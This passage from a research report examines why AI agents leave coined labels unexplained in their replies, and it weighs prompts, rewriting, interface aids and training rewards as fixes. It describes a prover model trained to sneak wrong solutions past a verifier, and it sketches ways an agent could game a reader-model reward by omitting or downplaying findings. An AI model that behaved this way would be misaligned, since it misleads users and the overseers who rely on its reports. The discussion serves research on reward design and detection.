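The two results are compatible. In the research system, a model scored overall readability, while Jiang and colleagues looked for specific expressions that a user couldn't interpret. A rewrite can fix many such expressions without making the prose much more readable overall.

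Zhu and colleagues also found that readability dropped from 51.3 to 44.8 when a single agent did both gathering and writing. That seems to favor a separate writing step, which had no clear benefit in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. But the single agent had only three sessions for both tasks, while the two-agent system had three for gathering and as many as it needed for writing. The extra sessions could explain the difference.

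### Results for individual models

The next table shows how many of each model's 32 replies failed. Jiang and colleagues report the rewriting results for the two DeepSeek models together, so both rows show their average.

| Model | Default | Notice | Requirements | Rewritten by DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23 | 27 | 17 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 14 | 17 | 12 |
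| GLM-5.3 | 19 | 19 | 15 | 19 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 18 | 13 | 15 | 12 |
| MiniMax M3 | 17 | 17 | 19 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15 | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 13 | 18 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| All, out of 256 | 134 | 127 | 109 | 91 |

With the notice, Claude Opus 5's failure rate rose from 72 to 84 percent. That looks alarming, but it is a net change of four replies. Suppose the notice had no effect, so that a reply whose verdict changed was equally likely to get better or worse. The result would be most surprising if exactly four verdicts had changed, all in the same direction. The probability of that is

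2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8

If more than four verdicts changed and some cancelled out, the result is even less surprising. MiniMax M3's increase under the requirements, from 53 to 59 percent, is a difference of only two replies, and the same calculation gives 1/2. Neither increase is good evidence that the instruction did harm.

The same caution applies to the improvements. Claude Opus 5 had six fewer failures with the requirements, a drop that would happen by chance about 3 percent of the time if no reply got worse, and more often if some did. Each model's 32 points also come from only four collaborations, so they aren't independent. The totals are much more reliable than any single row.

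For GLM-5.3, the requirements reduced the number of failures from 19 to 15, but rewriting didn't change it. For MiniMax M3, rewriting reduced the number and the requirements didn't change it. Language may be part of the reason for this difference, because the rewriting prompt specifies which language to use and the requirements don't. In the main experiment, about 16 percent of MiniMax M3's failures were in the wrong language, compared with none of GLM-5.3's. There were so few replies that chance could explain both results.

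Both remedies reduced failures in all four projects. The failure rate fell most in the project on mislabeled examples, from 73 percent to 53 percent with the requirements and 38 percent with rewriting.

### What companies advise developers to write

Anthropic recommends an addition to the prompt for Claude Fable 5 that resembles the requirements but is nearly three times as long, at about 185 words. Under this addition, the model may use shorthand between tool calls but should write the final message as the user's first look at any of the work. The message should open with the outcome, then give the one or two things the model needs from the user, explaining each as if it were new. The model should also leave behind the terms it developed while working or introduce them again, because "the vocabulary you built up while working is yours, not theirs".

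As for style, the model should write complete sentences, spell out terms, and avoid arrows, long hyphenated compounds and labels it made up earlier. It should also explain each file name, setting or other identifier separately, in ordinary language.

Unlike the requirements, the addition doesn't include an instruction to say where the user can check the evidence. A developer who wants users to verify the work would need to add one.

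Anthropic says the addition reduces the problem but reports no test of it. The nearest published support is Jiang and colleagues' experiment, which used different wording and didn't include Fable 5. If a developer puts the addition in the system prompt, it will also be far from the reply, as the notice was.

Developers have other reasons to run their own tests. In its general guide, Anthropic advises them to test a technique that it measured on one model before using it on another. It also warns that instructions written for earlier models are often too detailed for Fable 5 and can make its output worse. In its guide to Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says examples of the style a developer wants tend to work better than prohibitions, but the Fable 5 addition consists partly of prohibitions and contains no example of a good report.

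OpenAI says it optimized its recommended prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, against internal evaluations of correctness, completeness, quality, proper tool use and bias for action. "Quality" might include whether a user can understand the final message, but OpenAI doesn't list that separately.

### A tool for sending messages intact

Anthropic also suggests giving long-running agents a tool called send_to_user, which shows the user a message exactly as the agent wrote it and lets the agent carry on working. Anthropic recommends the tool for messages such as a draft the user asked for, an update with specific numbers, or the answer to a question the user asked partway through. Developers need to say in the system prompt when to use the tool, because Fable 5 rarely uses it otherwise. They also need to keep ordinary commentary out of it, or users will miss the important messages.

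The tool ensures that a message reaches the user, but not that the user can understand it. If an agent uses the tool to send "H2 confirmed", the developer receives two words they can't interpret.

The send_to_user tool could still help indirectly. An agent often can't tell whether anyone saw its commentary, but after a send_to_user call, its context contains a record of text that the product displayed. If the agent explained H2 in such a message, it could reasonably use the name later, at least until compaction removed the record. Anthropic doesn't report a test of the tool's effect on readability. A developer who combined the tool with Jiang and colleagues' requirements would also have to reword the requirements, which state that the user has seen only replies sent without tool calls.

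### Replacing names instead of hiding content

Zhang stopped the leaks in role-play by removing hidden content from the model's input. That remedy won't work unchanged here, because the agent has to tell the developer what was wrong with a file the developer has never seen.

Part of the idea might still carry over. Zhang's software replaced each hidden event with a description, and software could similarly replace "H2" in the record with "the two clocks disagree" before the agent writes its reply. This would keep the finding but remove the private name. The fact list didn't test this approach, because the agent wrote the list itself.

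Choosing better names in the first place would be simpler. Zhu and colleagues give their note-taking agent a checklist that rules out uninformative file names such as "source_1". If an agent calls its second theory "clock mismatch" instead of "H2", the name can slip into a reply without doing much harm. Nobody has reported testing whether such names make replies easier to understand, but choosing them takes almost no effort.

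### What the interface can show

A product can also make the unseen material easier to reach. The simplest way is to fold each tool output under a one-line entry that the user can open. The outputs often contain the missing information, since readers in Xu and colleagues' study could answer more questions from the whole terminal than from the reports alone. But the user has to know which entry to open, and a label like "H2" doesn't help them find it. If the label comes from the agent's hidden reasoning, the tool outputs may not explain it.

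Links solve the search problem by attaching the evidence to the claim. A link on "R07" could open the paper that the code stands for. In Zhu and colleagues' system, every statement in the notes must cite a saved web page, and the final report has citations too. But links can mislead. A judge model found that the cited page supported only 60 to 78 percent of the statements it checked, depending on which model wrote them. GPT-5 scored lowest, apparently because it tended to group several citations at the end of a paragraph. Those models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

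A glossary would explain a name when the user points at it. Software could find names to include by running the same search for unfamiliar identifiers as Jiang and colleagues' program, but would miss ordinary phrases such as "as noted above". Finding a definition is harder because an agent may never have written one down. A model would then have to write the entry, and could get it wrong.

Evidence on displays of this kind is limited. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface didn't clearly help people judge answers, but it didn't explain unfamiliar names, so we can't tell from their results whether a glossary would help.

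Developers can also tell the agent what the product displays. For products that hide tool output, Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.1 suggests following each hidden output with a note that only the model can see the full output, that the user's terminal shows a few lines at most, and that anything the user needs to read belongs in the reply. This is more specific than Jiang and colleagues' notice, because it appears next to the hidden output and includes an instruction for handling it. Anthropic doesn't report how well the note works.

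The same guide explains how to display the model's short progress notes as status lines. Users who watch these lines can learn the agent's vocabulary as it develops. For users who were away, Anthropic suggests asking for a closing recap that makes sense without the earlier messages.

### Length, extra calls and expert readers

Explaining names makes replies longer. Jiang and colleagues don't report reply length by condition, but the median reply in their main experiment had 2,143 characters, and replies with gaps had an average of 2.1 gaps. If each explanation takes 90 characters, or about 15 words, closing the gaps would add roughly 190 characters, or 9 percent. The requirements also include a next step and a place to check the evidence, so the real increase could be larger.

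An agent can make up for the extra length by leaving things out. The rewritten sentence about the password and the database has 22 words, compared with five for "H1 and H3 are out". But the developer may not need either version, since neither cause turned out to matter. For Fable 5, Anthropic advises shortening a reply by dropping details that wouldn't change what the reader does next, instead of using fragments and abbreviations.

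This distinction matters most for a model that already writes too much. Anthropic suggests asking Claude Opus 5 for brief, focused responses, and notes that having the model think less doesn't reliably shorten them. An agent asked to be brief could remove the explanations and keep the labels. Adding a rule against undefined names would reduce that risk, although Jiang and colleagues didn't test the combination.

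Rewriting takes time and costs money because a second model has to read the record of the work. Jiang and colleagues limited this record to its last 120,000 characters, or about 20,000 English words, so the passage that explains a label could be cut after a long session. The record may also contain confidential files, but DeepSeek V4 Pro is open-weight, so a company with enough computing power could run it on its own machines.

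Checking every reply and rewriting only those that fail can take more model calls than rewriting everything. The reader model takes up to two calls per reply, so if half the replies fail, checking and rewriting takes up to 2.5 calls per reply, compared with one for rewriting everything. Leaving good replies alone is a better reason to check first than saving calls. A simple search for unfamiliar identifiers could do some of that checking without a model.

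Explaining every term makes a report slower for experts to read. An analyst who works with A/B tests every day, for example, doesn't need an explanation of "CUPED". The requirement to define any name the user "has not seen" is ambiguous here, because a term can be absent from the conversation and still be familiar to the user. An agent should always explain or drop labels it coined itself, such as "crn_hierbm25_L", because even an expert can't know what they mean. It should decide whether to explain established terms based on what it knows about the user.

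Jiang and colleagues' experiment can't show how often the remedies explain too much. The reader model checks for missing information, so a reply that defined every technical term would pass. The annotators judged whether they could understand a reply, not whether it wasted their time. The annotators' reading times for originals and rewrites would be a useful first measure of over-explanation, but Jiang and colleagues don't report them.

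## Training models to write for someone who lacks their context

The remedies so far don't change the model itself, so a developer has to apply them to every reply. Training could teach a model to explain its terms without a reminder. Depending on what it rewards, training may also be part of the reason models don't already do so.

### Rewards that an undefined label doesn't affect

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or judge gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose an agent in training fixes the login test and reports "it was H2". The effect of the label "H2" depends on where the reward comes from.

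| Source of the reward | What it measures | Effect of writing "it was H2" |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic test | Whether the login test passes | None |
| A known final answer | Whether the agent's answer matches it | None, if the answer is right |
| A grader with the full record | Whether the work and the report are good | Little, because the grader can look up H2 |
| A grader with only the user's view | Whether the reply is good | A lower score, if the grader notices the label |

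The last column is inferred from what each reward measures, because no published study appears to have traced an agent's use of unexplained labels to its training.

The lack of a penalty would matter less if training left a model's writing alone. In one experiment at OpenAI, it did not.

### Correct solutions that people couldn't check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model got much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer and worked through the same problem in several ways. Late in training, they became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

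The researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. The contractors did this reliably for solutions from before the training, but became slower and less accurate as the training went on. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

To keep solutions checkable, Kirchner and colleagues added a second, much smaller model, the verifier, which estimates whether a solution is correct. The larger model, the prover, plays two roles. In its "helpful" role it tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in its "sneaky" role it tries to get wrong solutions past the verifier. Each round of training has three steps:

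1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover gets a new set of problems, with a random role for each, and learns to convince the verifier.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's examples, and both models go back to their starting versions for the next round.

The reward in the second step depends on s, the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role:

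- if s ≤ 0, the reward is −1
- if s > 0 and the solution fits the role, the reward is s
- if s > 0 and the solution doesn't fit the role, the reward is −s

A correct solution with s = 0.8 therefore earns 0.8 in the helpful role and loses 0.8 in the sneaky one. The sneaky role forces the verifier to learn to recognize subtle mistakes rather than just reward a confident style.

Over the rounds of training, contractors got faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as those from before the training, although the prover now solved far more problems. But they got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, according to a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. The method therefore also produces a model that is good at writing convincing wrong solutions.

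A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well. When the two were the same size, the prover solved many problems, but its solutions were hard to follow. Training became unstable with a verifier ten thousand times smaller than the prover. Kirchner and colleagues say that poorly chosen training settings could explain some of this.

Training the prover to be clearer made it less accurate, which the researchers call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60 percent, compared with 80 percent for the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the loss was larger than necessary because the prover had to work out the answer in the same text that it showed the verifier. They suggested having one model solve the problem and another turn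 its work into a readable proof.

Kim and Lee tried this with small, older models. They trained a solver only for accuracy, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form a verifier could check. The solver got 57.0 percent of the test problems right and the translator 56.9 percent, while their version of the original game reached only 22.3 percent. The result is encouraging, but they didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also note that their version of the original game had no separate space for reasoning, which could account for some of its low score.

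### A weak reader and an uninformed one

These experiments are only partly relevant to agents, because the verifier sees the same problem as the prover and is just worse at math. Kirchner and colleagues describe the difference between the two models as a gap in capability, not in privileged information. The developer in the login example might be a better engineer than the agent and still have no way to tell what H2 is. A small verifier with the full record of the session could look up H2 as easily as a large one.

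The method would therefore need a verifier that is given only what the user can see. It would also need a clearer definition of legibility. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers have defined legibility inconsistently, for example as whether a weak model can catch bad answers or whether a person can follow the text. Neither definition accounts for what the reader has had a chance to see.

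### Rewarding what happens later in the conversation

If an agent shortens a reply by ten words, the user may have to send an extra message. Scoring each reply by itself misses that extra message, but scoring the conversation that follows could capture it. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method that scores replies this way.

Let g be the user's goal, h the conversation so far and m the model's next message. A simulated user and the model continue the conversation, which produces a future f. The reward for m is the average score of the whole conversation over the possible futures:

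reward(m) = average over f of R(h, m, f; g)

The score R rises with success at the task, such as code that passes its tests, and with a judge model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. It falls with the number of tokens the user has to read and write, up to a limit. To save computing time, the simulation covers only the next couple of turns.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model immediately writes code and makes several choices the user never asked for, such as removing common words. A model trained by Wu and colleagues first asks which splitting tool the user prefers and how to handle errors. A judge of helpfulness preferred the immediate code, which looked more complete, but the multi-turn reward was higher for the questions because they led to a correct function.

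Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with the method and compared it with the original model, which they tested with and without a prompt encouraging it to ask questions. They used GPT-4o-mini to simulate the user.

| Task and measure | Untrained | Untrained, with the prompt | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: similarity to a target article (BLEU score) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding: share of programs that pass | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
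| Math: share of correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Math: tokens the model wrote per conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |

The table shows the version of the trained model that kept learning from new simulated conversations through comparisons of better and worse replies. The improvements are modest in absolute terms. A judge model also rated this version's conversations as far more interactive, but that result is less informative because the training rewarded interactivity directly.

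Better evidence comes from a study in which 201 people wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements with one of the three assistants. People who used the trained model were 17.6 percent more satisfied and spent 10.4 percent less time than those who used the untrained one, but some complained that it asked for information they had already given. In a separate test on questions about short texts, the trained model asked for clarification in 53 percent of ambiguous cases, up from 16 percent, but answered clear questions directly only 72 percent of the time, down from 90 percent.

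This kind of reward could discourage an agent from using "H2" without explaining it. A simulated developer who read the label would have to ask what it meant, which would add tokens and delay the decision about the sales report. But Wu and colleagues trained on ordinary conversations, in which the model had no tool outputs or notes to refer to. The reward would also work only if the simulated user asked about the label, since a reply of "great, thanks" would make the unexplained label look efficient.

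### Simulated users with less information

Training with simulated users has since become common. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes simulated users that range from cooperative to vague and emotional. *MIMESIS* (2026) uses human conversations to train models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to behave like real users, so that agents can practice with them. The simulated user reasons about each message it receives, but the agent never sees this reasoning, so the user could be confused without mentioning it, as real users often are.

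In most of this work, the user has information that the agent needs. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents with simulated customers who left out some of what they should have said. When customers left things out, the success rate of an agent trained with fully informative customers fell by 11 to 13 percentage points, and training with the less informative ones didn't reliably reverse the drop. Reinforcement learning still helped much more than an instruction did. On one benchmark, telling agents that a customer's answer might be incomplete made them ask questions five times as often but barely changed their success rate, while training raised it by 16.8 points.

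That resembles the difference between telling an agent what the user has seen and getting it to use that information. In this task, though, the agent has to obtain missing information, whereas in the login problem it has to supply it.

*KnowSim* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what an agent's reader needs. Its simulated user has an explicit record of which concepts it knows, and the record changes during the conversation. A graph shows which concepts a person needs before learning others. The user can be unaware of a concept, struggle with it, be partly familiar with it, or know it well. A good explanation moves a concept up one level if the user already understands the concepts it depends on. Merely naming a concept can move it from "unaware" to "struggling" but no further, and too many unfamiliar concepts at once slow all learning.

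The researchers checked KnowSim against 705 conversations between people and AI assistants. When people's results clearly favored one assistant or teaching style over another, KnowSim's results favored the same one 73 to 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best model depended on the user. Of nine models, DeepSeek V4 taught simulated novices the most, while Gemini 3.1 Pro served advanced users best.

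So far KnowSim is a method of evaluation, and its graph holds general concepts such as those in a math problem. To use it with an agent, researchers would have to add the names the agent coined during the session and initially mark each one "unaware".

### When the simulated user knows too much

A language model that plays an uninformed user still has everything it learned in training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, tested whether it can ignore that knowledge. They had models play people with little knowledge of a field and rate both obscure real things, such as the supplement psyllium husk, and invented ones with similar names, such as "Psyllyer humb". In each prompt, they told the model that the person had never heard of the thing being rated.

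When asked directly, the simulated people never claimed to know a real item, but their ratings suggested that they did. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than invented ones. For items with a bad record, the difference depended on the question. They rated hazardous household chemicals 0.57 points below their invented counterparts, but brands with a poor record 0.63 points above theirs. The real names may sound more plausible than the invented ones, despite attempts to match them, and no human participants rated the same items for comparison.

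The effects are fairly small, but they show that asking a simulated user what it knows isn't a sufficient check. According to *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), other researchers have found a curse of knowledge in simulated students and simulated search engine users. In training, a simulated user with this flaw might say it doesn't know what H2 is and still respond as if it did. The agent would then earn a reward for a reply that would confuse a real person.

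Benchmark designers usually deal with this by giving the simulated user less information. In *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), the simulated user works from a fixed list of requests and can't see the preferences the agent has to discover. In *MultiVerse* (2026), the simulated user has a few hidden details and mostly reveals them only when asked directly. *MultiVerse* also cites an earlier benchmark whose designers found simulator errors in 40 to 47 percent of conversations with an inherited simulator. They found errors in only 16 percent of conversations in a new set of tasks that limited the user's behavior more tightly.

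The same approach works especially well for coined labels. A simulated user that never receives the agent's notes can only guess what "H2" meant in them, because no model could have learned that in training. Established jargon is harder because a model may have learned a term like "CUPED" in training and, even without the notes, not notice that another reader would have to ask what it means.

### How often usable replies turn up by chance

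Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does some of the time. If an agent never wrote a usable reply, every attempt would get the same low score and it would have nothing to learn from. Jiang and colleagues tested how often Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that wasn't in their main experiment, writes usable replies.

Researchers picked 100 points at which this model was about to reply. At each point, the model wrote 16 replies without special instructions and 16 in a new conversation that included the requirements for a good reply. A reply counted as usable if the reader model, which sees only what the user sees, accepted it twice.

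If c of the 16 replies at some point are usable, the chance that a random selection of k replies includes at least one of them is

1 − C(16 − c, k) / C(16, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. With four usable replies, for example, a random selection of four includes at least one of them 73 percent of the time. The table shows the averages over all 100 points.

| Number of replies | Default | With requirements |
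|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 52% |
| 4 | 65% | 84% |
| 16 | 81% | 97% |

With the requirements, the model wrote at least one usable reply at 97 of the 100 points. Some points were much harder than others. Four replies included a usable one 84 percent of the time, but they would have done so about 95 percent of the time if every reply had the same 52 percent chance of being usable.

A developer could use this directly by having the agent write several replies and sending one that the reader model accepts. The disadvantage is that more attempts also give the reader model more chances to make a mistake. In the comparison with human judges, it passed about 10 percent of the replies that most people failed. Suppose that none of 16 replies is actually usable and that its mistakes on different replies are independent. If checking a reply twice adds nothing, because the reader model repeats its mistakes,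 it will accept at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − 0.105)¹⁶ ≈ 0.83

If the two checks are independent, the probability falls to about 0.16. The true value is probably in between, so the 97 percent is likely too high. The test also didn't measure whether the accepted replies were accurate and complete.

The numbers make training plausible. Even without instructions, the model wrote at least one usable reply at 81 points, and only 36 percent of its replies were usable overall, so many points must have had both good and bad replies to compare. But Jiang and colleagues didn't train a model, so their result can't show whether a trained agent would keep explaining its terms on new kinds of work or just learn what the reader model accepts.

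### The reader model as a reward

A simple reward could give a reply one point for answering the request in the user's language and subtract a quarter point for each information gap. Let a be 1 if the reply answers the request in the right language and 0 otherwise, and let g be the number of gaps:

reward = a − g/4

The original login reply has at least four gaps: H1, H2, H3 and "as noted above", so it would score 0 or less. The clear version, which explains the clock and asks about the sales report, would score 1. But "The login test passes again" would also score 1, even though it leaves out the cause and the change to the sales report.

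The reward therefore needs other measures alongside it. The table lists four things an agent might learn from the simple version, each with a measure that could catch it.

| What the agent might learn | Example | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| To satisfy the reader model without informing the user | "It was H2 (my second hypothesis)" | Blind judgments by people |
| To explain too much | Telling a developer what a server is | Reading time, or how many explanations were new to the user |
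| To leave out whatever is hard to explain | "The login test passes again" | A count of omissions by a checker with the full record |
| To write clear but false statements | "The change affects nothing else" | A count of errors by the same checker |

An agent could exploit the reader model's rules. The reader model has to find a passage that answers its question about H2, and it may accept "my second hypothesis" even though the developer would learn nothing about clocks from that phrase. The rules also ignore file names, so "see H2.md" might pass too.

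In one version of their experiment, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solutions were correct. In each round, they trained the prover until its accuracy fell below 20 percent. Retraining the verifier on the misleading solutions generally made it harder to fool, but in a pilot study, people showed no clear improvement in judging the solutions.

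For agents, the best protection is probably to have people regularly judge a sample of replies while seeing only what the user saw. If the reader model's scores rise and theirs don't, the agent is gaming the reward. A model from another company, not used in training, would provide a cheaper warning, although it might share some of the reader model's weaknesses. Developers could also retrain the reader model on replies that it accepted and people rejected.

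KnowSim has a measure that would catch unnecessary definitions. For a single message, let P be the share of the explained concepts that the user learned something from, and let R be the share of the concepts the user was ready to learn that the message actually taught. The measure combines them:

2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a developer needs two things explained, and a reply explains both, along with three things the developer already knows. Then P is 0.4 and R is 1, so the reply scores 0.57. Leaving out the three unnecessary explanations raises the score to 1.

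A simple limit on length would be a poor substitute because "H2" is shorter than any explanation of it. The penalty Wu and colleagues used is better in this respect because it covers the whole conversation, including any follow-up question.

To catch missing and false content, developers could use a checker model like the one Jiang and colleagues built. If they also subtracted a quarter point for each error or omission, "The login test passes again" would score 0.5, provided the checker counts the cause and the sales report as key results. Jiang and colleagues used the same Gemini model as both reader and checker, but a different model would be a safer choice for the checker in training, because an agent might find a weakness that the reader and checker share. The reward should also use the checker's separate list of problems that a reply plays down, because an agent could otherwise avoid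 the penalty for an omission by mentioning a problem in harmless-sounding words.

An agent could learn to game each of these measures. If it loses points for omissions, it may list every minor finding, and if it loses points for unnecessary explanations, it may stop explaining things that some users need. Choosing how much weight to give each measure would take experiments with people. No published experiment appears to have trained an agent with this kind of reward.

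### What OpenAI's Model Spec asks for

Companies also publish standards for how their models should behave, and a standard could require graders to penalize replies that users can't understand. OpenAI's standard is the Model Spec. In *sharing the latest model spec*, OpenAI described an earlier version whose style section aimed for "clarity and usability". The April 2025 version discussed mistakes in carrying out a task and listed giving users the information they need as one way to limit the damage.

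In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized the Model Spec around five values, two of which are directly relevant here. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model does and what it is uncertain about, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves".

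"Fixed, it was H2" is truthful, so a narrow reading of honesty would allow it. But it falls short on human agency, because the developer can't understand the change or decide whether to accept its effect on the sales report. The same revision removed much of the detailed style guidance, so the model relies more on its own judgment about what a particular reader needs.

Anthropic's advice that Claude Fable 5 drop its working vocabulary is far more specific, but developers have to add it to their prompts. A broad value covers situations that nobody thought to list, but it is harder to turn into a reward because graders have to decide for themselves whether a reply helped the user understand.
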